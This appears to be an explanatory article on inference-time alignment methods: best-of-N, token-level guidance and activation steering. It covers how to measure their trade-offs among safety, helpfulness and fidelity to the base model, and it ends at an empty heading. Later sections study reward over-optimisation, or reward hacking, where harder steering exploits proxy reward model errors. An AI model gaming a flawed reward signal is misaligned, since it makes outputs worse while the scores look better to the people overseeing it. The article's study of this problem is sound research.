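# Trade-offs between safety, helpfulness and fidelity to the base model in inference-time alignment, and how to measure them

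## Steering a frozen language model, and what can be gained or lost

Inference-time alignment changes how a language model behaves while it generates text, without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. It is also called test-time or decoding-time alignment. The usual alternative is to train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and the developer adjusts the weights towards the kind they prefer. Further training is expensive, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the model or the goal changes. An inference-time method acts on each answer as the model produces it, by selecting among several drafts, changing the probabilities of individual words, or altering the numbers that pass through the network.

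Every such method has an adjustable steering strength, which controls how much it changes the model's output. A weak setting leaves most harmful answers in place. A strong one may remove more of them, but it may also make the model refuse reasonable requests, drift off topic, or write differently from the unsteered model. Researchers disagree about how to manage this trade-off and how to measure it.

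*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 230 papers, covering methods that include prompts, separate safety filters and teams of cooperating models. The trade-off between safety and everything else is easiest to see in three families of methods that have an explicit strength setting: best-of-N sampling, token-level guidance and activation steering.

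### How a model produces an answer, and how others score it

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

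$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Papers in this field call $\pi$ a policy, and call the unmodified model the base model or reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The base model may already have gone through safety training before steering begins.

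Most methods need something to score the text. A reward model is a network that gives a response a single number, here for helpfulness. A cost model does the same for harm. A judge is a general-purpose language model that a researcher prompts to rate or label responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses reward and cost models trained on separate human labels, but much of the earlier work used one reward model that mixed helpfulness and harm.

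The standard recipe for training a reward model $r$ starts from pairs in which people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores of two complete responses enters the formula, and this causes trouble for some of the methods below.

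### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws $N$ complete responses from the base model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. $N$ sets the strength of the steering. At $N = 1$ the user gets the base model's ordinary output, and each further draw gives the reward model another candidate to score. The text stays as fluent as usual because the base model wrote every candidate unaided. However, the method cannot return a response that the base model did not produce in those $N$ draws. If a model refuses some dangerous request one time in fifty, twenty draws contain a refusal only about a third of the time.

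Rejection sampling, a close relative of best-of-$N$, draws responses until one clears a reward threshold, so the threshold plays the role of $N$. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a blockwise version of best-of-$K$, which draws $K$ continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the best, and continues from there. This version reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-$K$ with a $K$ up to ten times smaller.

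### Token-level guidance

Token-level methods change the odds at each step instead of waiting for a finished answer. An early and much-used example comes from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. At each step the procedure takes the $k$ most probable tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. Each candidate token $v$ then gets the total

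$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

where LM is the model's own output for the token and $w$ is the strength. The greedy variant takes the token with the highest total; another variant samples among the $k$ candidates. At $w = 0$ the greedy variant is plain greedy decoding.

Khanov and colleagues tested the rule on LLaMA-7B, after fine-tuning it on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. With $w = 1.5$, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. This figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the same model was used to steer the text and score it, but GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated the steered answers equal or better in 64.33% of comparisons. As the weight increased, average reward rose and then fell. Coherence, which they measured as the similarity in meaning between prompt and continuation,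 held up at weights of 0.5 and 1 but dropped when the weight became too large. They suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately over tokens that lead to a good finished text.

Later papers define LM differently. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the token's probability, while Chittepu and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in the general token-level rule. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05 differ by 0.45 in probability but by 2.3 in log probability, so reversing their order takes about five times the weight when LM is the logarithm. The same weight may therefore not have the same effect in different papers.

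Controlled Decoding, the main method of Mudgal and colleagues, replaces the reward of the unfinished text with a value function, which gives the expected final reward if the base model wrote the rest.

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

It then multiplies the base model's probability for each token by an exponential of that value and renormalises:

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\exp\big(\lambda V(x, y_{1:t})\big)$$

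This is an exponential tilt, also known as the Gibbs policy, and it is the exact solution to a problem that trades off expected reward against distance from the base model. The strength of the tilt is $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the base model is unchanged, and as $\lambda$ grows, probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest value. No token's probability drops to zero, though at high $\lambda$ this makes little practical difference.

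CARDS, short for Cascade Reward Sampling, works on pieces of text between a token and a full response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, let the base model write until its uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, passes a threshold. A jump in uncertainty tends to mark the start of a new unit of meaning, so the text before it should be a complete segment. The reward model scores the response up to that point, and the procedure draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the segment if

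$$\epsilon < \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_{\text{so far}}) - \tau_r}{\beta}\right)$$

A segment that scores above the threshold $\tau_r$ always passes, while one that scores below it sometimes passes, less often when $\beta$ is small. If a segment is rejected, the base model writes a new one. The threshold rises towards a final target $r^*$ as the response gets longer. This target controls the steering strength, because a higher $r^*$ leads to more rejected segments.

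These rules divide computation very differently between the language model and the reward model. In Li and colleagues' timings on LLaMA-7B, best-of-20 took 2,560 passes through the language model and 20 through the reward model for each response. ARGS took 128 language model passes and 5,120 reward model passes, since it scores forty candidates at every token. CARDS took about 833 and 39. Generating a hundred responses took 235 minutes with best-of-20, 239 with ARGS and 76 with CARDS.

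The strength settings also use the scorer's units, so their values are meaningful only if the scorer is known. Einbinder and colleagues use a score that is a probability, so they try values of $r^*$ from 0.05 to 0.95. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) sets the threshold for its rejection-sampling baseline at 12.0 because its reward model uses a different scale.

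### Activation steering

The third family reaches inside the network. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer hands the next a long list of numbers for every token position, the activations, and the running total that travels from layer to layer is the residual stream. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

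Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector, and the coefficient $\alpha$ is the strength. The remaining layers process the altered activation as usual, which changes the next-token probabilities.

The vector is usually the difference between the model's activations on opposed prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour of interest and the other with the letter for its opposite. The averaged vector roughly represents the behaviour, and the method adds it at every position after the user's prompt. Making a vector takes less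 than five minutes on a single graphics processor, and no reward model has to run while the model answers.

In their tests, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.56 with a multiplier of −1 and 0.86 with a multiplier of +1. Steering worked less well on other behaviours. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless, the figures were 0.63, 0.56 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy. When the model wrote freely instead of picking a letter, both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger multipliers made the text worse, and the researchers restricted the range they used.

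The coefficient also gives less precise control than it appears to. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that plain addition ignores how much of the behaviour the model is already showing, so the same $\alpha$ can produce different amounts of it on different prompts. More generally, *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the hidden state it is added to and on everything the network computes afterwards. In Controlled Decoding, one can calculate the steered probabilities from the base model's probabilities and the values, but in activation steering one has to run the steered model to find them.

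### Why unfinished text is hard to score

ARGS and similar methods depend on reward scores for text that stops mid-sentence. An answer that begins "If you mix bleach and ammonia" may continue as a warning or a recipe, and a reward model trained only on complete answers won't necessarily score that fragment sensibly.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that this worry is justified in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. A reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss while giving unfinished responses any values, because the loss compares only complete responses. Their example is a reward model that gives zero to every unfinished response and the correct reward to every complete one. It ranks complete responses perfectly, but in a token-level method it would leave the base model's choice of every token except the last unchanged.

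The theorem concerns what training permits rather than what trained networks do. The gains that Khanov and colleagues measured suggest that real reward models carry some information about prefixes. Still, the mismatch seems to reduce helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found that ARGS did poorly on helpfulness whether trained reward models or GPT-4o-mini did the grading. Controlled Decoding was the strongest token-level method under GPT-4o-mini, but by the reward model's scores it too was less helpful than the unsteered model. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its lead over ARGS to how the two methods score unfinished text.

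Researchers have proposed several fixes. Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes, giving each prefix the label of the response it came from. This is a strong assumption, since a losing response may have started well, and their method did no better than ARGS in Chittepu and colleagues' comparison. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate network to predict the value function. One version learns from the final rewards of responses that the base model has completed. In another, the target at each step is the average of the network's own predictions over the possible next tokens, except at the end, where the target is the true reward.

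*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion instead of its average one. A prefix that ends badly nine times in ten but allows one excellent ending would get a low score under the average and a high score under the best case. The average is the right guide if the base model will finish the text alone, while the best case makes sense only if the decoder can reliably find the good ending.

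Li and colleagues keep the ordinary reward model but apply it only at the end of complete segments. On HH-RLHF prompts, they found that these scores correlated strongly with the score of the finished response, and much better than scores taken at fixed intervals. *TreeBoN* (2024) found little correlation between partial and final scores when responses longer than 128 tokens were cut at a third of their length, even at semantic boundaries. Both findings can hold because the response lengths differ. The ARGS experiments also capped responses at 128 tokens, so the favourable evidence for steering with an ordinary reward model comes from answers about a paragraph long.

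### The first trade-offs: toxicity, fluency and the alignment tax

Researchers were weighing safety against other qualities before the current methods existed. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and measured how often language models continued them with toxic text. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48% of the non-toxic openings. Banning a list of offensive words lowered this only to 43%, and raising the logits of non-toxic tokens by an adjustable amount lowered it to 39%. None of the methods tested prevented toxic continuations entirely.

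Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, then steered GPT-2 with two other language models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. Their rule adds the difference between the two sets of logits to those of the base model:

$$\tilde{P} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

They reported what steering made worse as well as what it improved. In the table below, toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower perplexity indicates more fluent writing. Diversity is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

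| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| GeDi, an earlier token-level method | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, full | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 2.0$ after looking at how detoxification traded off against fluency. Their choice already involved every part of the general problem: a strength setting, a safety score, a measure of damage, and a judgment made by eye.

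*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses "alignment tax" to mean the performance a model loses when someone makes it better behaved. The intervention it measured was a 4,600-word prompt of exemplary conversations, which left the weights unchanged. Small models got worse at tasks such as programming with the prompt, while large ones performed roughly the same with or without it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) defines the tax as an additional cost of aligning a model, and warns that developers may not adopt techniques with a high tax.

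### Safety, helpfulness and fidelity

Safety is how rarely a model's responses are harmful, as scored by a classifier, a cost model or a judge. Helpfulness is how well the responses serve the user's legitimate request. Under Askell and colleagues' definitions, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at any task that is not harmful, and a harmless one politely refuses to aid a dangerous act. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb therefore does not make a model less helpful, but refusing to explain how bomb disposal works does. Askell and colleagues still expected the criteria to conflict, and wrote that the best behaviour would involve a compromise between them.

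A higher reward does not necessarily mean a safer model. On Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues raised the average reward from 5.05 to 7.61 with best-of-N and to 8.85 with ARGS. On one set of harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks also rose, from 0.85 to 0.88 with best-of-N and to 0.90 with ARGS. Both methods favoured responses that the reward model scored highly, and safety was only part of what raised the score.

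Fidelity is how close the steered model stays to the base model. One can look for closeness in the actual responses, as Einbinder and colleagues do when they convert both models' answers to the same prompt into vectors that represent meaning and compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical answers. Or one can compare the two probability distributions, most often by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

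$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This measure is the average, over responses drawn from the steered model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the steered model makes each response than the base model does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Responses that the steered model gives often but the base model would almost never give add heavily to it, while responses that steering has suppressed count for little.

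A toy example shows how the methods compare on this scale. Suppose a base model gives one of two single-step answers, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and a scorer rates A at 0.5 and B at 0.9.

| Rule and setting | Probability of B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0 |
| Controlled Decoding, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| CARDS acceptance rule, threshold 0.8, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
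| Best-of-N, $N = 4$ | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Controlled Decoding, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Greedy ARGS, $w$ large enough to prefer B | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The settings 2, 0.8, 4 and 10 cannot be compared directly, but we can compare the distances they produce. For best-of-N with long responses, the exact divergence is hard to compute, so Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 0.64 for $N = 4$.

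### Dominance and the frontier

With three measures, one setting is seldom simply better than another. Take three settings with the following scores for safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model, all on scales where higher is better:

| Setting | Safety | Helpfulness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Setting P | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Setting Q | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

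One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. P dominates Q because it is safer, more helpful and closer to the base model, so there is no reason to choose Q on these three measures. P scores 0.08 higher than the unsteered model on safety but 0.02 lower on helpfulness and 0.10 lower on similarity, so neither dominates the other. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model is for. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of the unsteered model and P.

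Whether P dominates Q depends on what one measures and on the sample size. If fluency counted and Q wrote more fluently than P, Q would be back on the frontier. Einbinder and colleagues average each point over 500 prompts, so the standard error of a safety rate near 0.92 is about 0.012, which is larger than the gap in safety between P and Q.

Running one method at many strengths gives a trade-off curve, and the setting someone would use in practice is its operating point. One method can do better at low strengths and another at high strengths, so if each is tested at only one setting, the result may depend more on the settings than on the methods. Bai and colleagues say the field still lacks standard benchmarks that trace the frontier rather than report a single operating point.

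## The view that distance from the base model is a budget

A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it makes mistakes. These do little damage when a method chooses among answers the base model often gives, because developers usually train the reward model on similar answers. Stronger steering favours rarer answers, which the reward model scores less reliably, and can weaken abilities that the score doesn't measure. One influential view is therefore that developers should treat KL divergence from the base model as a budget, get as much reward as possible within it, and compare methods only at equal KL.

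Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call such comparisons customary and take a small divergence to mean that the model has largely kept its capabilities. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove a version of this for log-linear models, a simplified class. In these models, a KL penalty has much the same effect as training on the original and new tasks together.

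A more general argument comes from a bound in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Suppose the true quality $R$ of the base model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a steered model stays within a KL budget $K$. For any $t > 0$, a standard inequality gives

$$t \cdot \text{gain} \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] = K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

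Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ shows that the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same reasoning works for losses. If fluency, for example, is normally distributed among the base model's answers with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average cannot fall by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limit holds even if nobody measures fluency, whereas tests can only catch losses in the properties they measure.

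However, this protection is loose. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, so the average steered answer can still be worse than 97% of the base model's. A KL budget also doesn't directly limit harm, which is why Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, starts from a safety limit instead.

### The exponential tilt as the best use of a budget

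The usual way to formalise the budget is to charge a price $\beta$ for each nat and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two terms gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

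The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, where the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore the exponential tilt $\pi^*$, with strength $\lambda = 1/\beta$. A fixed limit on KL from the base model leads to the same family of policies, with $\beta$ chosen so that the policy reaches the limit.

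In the earlier toy example, answer A has reward 0.5 and answer B has reward 0.9. At $\beta = 0.5$, the tilt raises the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.60. The expected reward is then 0.74 and the KL penalty is 0.04, for a net score of 0.70. The unsteered model scores 0.66 with no penalty. Always giving B has a reward of 0.90 but a penalty of 0.46, for a net score of 0.44.

Sampling from the tilt is much harder than writing it down, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that one can build the tilt step by step, multiplying each step's probabilities by the exponential of a soft value function:

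$$v(x, y_{1:t}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Controlled Decoding uses the average reward instead, which can produce very different weights. For example, one prefix might always end with reward 0.5, while another ends with reward 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, so Controlled Decoding gives them equal weight. With $\lambda = 10$, the soft value gives the second prefix 74 times as much weight as the first, because steering at later steps will make the ending with reward 1 much more likely.

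Even with perfect soft values, exact rejection sampling takes exponentially more compute as $\beta$ falls. Madhow and colleagues learn acceptance thresholds that reduce the compute but make sampling somewhat less accurate. On a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over many steps, their method matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries on a fixed prompt.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler approximation called Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random $N$. It sets $N$ to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilt with the same expected reward by at most 0.007 nats.

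### What best-of-N costs

Ordinary best-of-N also comes close to the best possible trade-off. To see what it costs, replace each reward by its percentile $u$ among the base model's responses to the prompt. A single draw has a uniform percentile between 0 and 1, and the best of $N$ draws has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

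since the average of $\log u$ under the new density is $-1/N$. The win rate is the probability that a best-of-N response scores higher than a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting as half. This amounts to drawing $N+1$ responses and asking whether the best one is among the first $N$, so the win rate is $N/(N+1)$.

| $N$ | KL by the formula (nats) | Win rate, $N/(N+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
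| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 |

The gain in win rate per nat of distance from the base model shrinks quickly. Going from 4 draws to 16 adds 0.14 to the win rate and 1.20 nats to the distance, while going from 16 to 64 adds 0.04 to the win rate and 1.34 nats to the distance.

Both calculations assume that the model never produces the same response twice and that no two responses tie. Many papers nevertheless used the KL formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper bound, and that $N/(N+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate.

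Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the better output with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. As $N$ grows, the policy approaches one that always gives this output, and the KL divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The win rate against the base model approaches 0.75, because the base model gives the same output half the time and a tie counts as half a win. But the formula's value grows without limit. At $N = 64$ it is 3.17 nats, more than four times the true figure, so a graph that uses the formula makes best-of-N look worse than it is.

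The size of the error depends on the probability $\varepsilon$ that the base model gives to the chosen response. The formula is accurate when $N\varepsilon$ is far below 1 and can be badly wrong when $N\varepsilon$ is far above 1. It is usually accurate for long, open-ended answers. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at around $N = 20$. It may also be loose for models that refuse harmful requests in a few stock phrases. They also propose an estimator that uses $\varepsilon$ and closely follows the true divergence in their numerical tests.

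The equal-KL rule can reverse a ranking based on computation. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-N with rejection sampling. If a fraction $w$ of responses clear the reward threshold, rejection sampling has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$, a win rate of $1 - w/2$, and an average of $1/w$ draws. To match the 0.80 win rate of best-of-4, it needs only 2.5 draws on average instead of four, but its KL divergence is 0.92 nats instead of 0.64. The better choice therefore depends on whether computation or divergence is more limited.

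If rewards are normally distributed and the scorer is perfect, the best of 4 draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, while the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound is 1.13. For 16 draws, the figures are 1.77 and 1.92. Best-of-N therefore achieves over 90% of the largest gain possible at its KL divergence from the base model. A more elaborate method can't do much better on this measure, though it could still do better in practice by handling an imperfect scorer more carefully.

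### Training a model that will later use best-of-N

Best-of-N can also change how a developer should train the base model. Standard training rewards a good single answer, but with best-of-N only one of several answers has to be good. Balashankar and colleagues therefore maximise the win rate after the inference-time procedure has run, minus a KL penalty. They prove that ordinary KL-penalised training finds the optimum for any such procedure if it uses a suitably transformed reward.

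Finding the exact transformation takes too much computation for real models, so the practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, approximates it in two steps. It first replaces each response's reward with the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, which puts every scorer on the same 0-to-1 scale. It then applies a function chosen for the inference-time procedure and trains on the result. The best-of-N tests covered helpful dialogue and summarisation. The harmlessness tests assumed an attacker who tries $N$ times and keeps the worst response. InfAlign-CTRL improved the win rate after these procedures by 3–8% over other training methods.

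The KL penalty in this objective covers only the change that training makes to the model. Best-of-N then moves the output further, so a budget for the whole system would have to include both changes.

### What happens when steering goes too far

Because reward models are imperfect, steering harder often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced what is now the standard way to measure it. Collecting human ratings at every steering strength is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, steered with the proxies, and scored the results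 with the gold model.

For best-of-N, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, so spending four times the KL of the peak cancels the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave higher gold rewards.

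Other results in the same paper are evidence against the budget view. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. Divergence can increase a lot through changes unrelated to the reward, and even a small change can alter behaviour substantially if it is well aimed.

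More recently, Khalaf and colleagues studied inference-time methods and defined the hacking threshold as the strength beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence continue to rise. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for its highest-scoring responses. True reward still rose and then fell as $N$ increased, and their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, found the value of $N$ at the peak. They also tried soft best-of-N, which picks among the $N$ candidates at random with probabilities that favour high scores. When only the top 5% had errors, a well-chosen softness gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once $N$ reached about 50.

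In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with 25% label noise. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking appeared, an ordinary search over settings found the steering strength with the highest true reward. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, and for those, no steering worked best. HedgeTune needs a sample of responses with true scores, which a developer has to get from people or from a better but slower judge.

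HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as steering increases. This claim is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-N, the average is $0.6^N - 0.4^N + 1 - 0.99^N$. It rises from 0.21 at $N = 1$ to 0.22 at $N = 2$, drops to 0.09 at $N = 8$, and reaches 0.47 at $N = 64$. The average reverses at most once if the true reward rises and then falls with the proxy score, which is the usual picture of over-optimisation. For scorers that don't fit this pattern, a search for a single peak may find the wrong one.

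### Whether KL is the right penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, accept that steering should stay near the base model but question whether KL is the right measure of distance. They compare best-of-N with a target policy that gives good answers. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient, the average over the target's responses of how many times more likely the target is to give them than the base model. If $N$ is large enough, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target's true reward by at most

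$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

With more draws, the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model scores too highly, which increases the second. Huang and colleagues prove that this second loss does grow with $N$ in some cases, and that even with the best $N$, best-of-N can do worse than another method could.

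The exponential tilt has a similar weakness. Suppose the base model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tilt multiplies that answer's probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. After renormalising, the answer appears 69% of the time. The KL penalty does not prevent this because the penalty for favouring a rare answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

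Huang and colleagues replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in probability ratios:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The best policy under this penalty is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\{0, (r(x,y) - c)/\beta\}$, where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the example above, with the same $\beta$, the multiplier is about 11, and the bad answer appears about once in 900 times. This shows how differently the two penalties treat rare answers with high scores. It doesn't show that chi-squared works better at equal strength, because the same $\beta$ doesn't give the two penalties the same strength.

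Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples approximately from this policy by drawing responses and rejecting some of them. They proved that with a suitable $\beta$ it achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, while the KL tilt can fail to do so whatever the value of $\beta$. The table below shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy, relative to the unsteered model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used up to 8,192 draws per prompt, and the reward models are listed in order of size.

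| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.10 | +5.61 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.12 | +12.44 |

The new algorithm prevented a loss with the weakest scorer but made little difference with the stronger ones. The comparison also favours it, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for their algorithm but fixed $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N. They note that many of the differences across their tasks are not statistically significant. They suspect this is because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well in that case.

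Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object to any divergence limit on the whole distribution because it penalises unusual responses equally, whether the reward model has scored them wrongly or they are better than usual. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward.

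The test of this correction used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST scorer. Ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy on GSM8K and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. With the correction, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, ordinary best-of-N fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and the corrected version fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response did better than either, with 22.1% at $N = 512$. The reward model therefore made selection worse in that test, and a KL budget could only have limited the harm.

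### How large the budget should be

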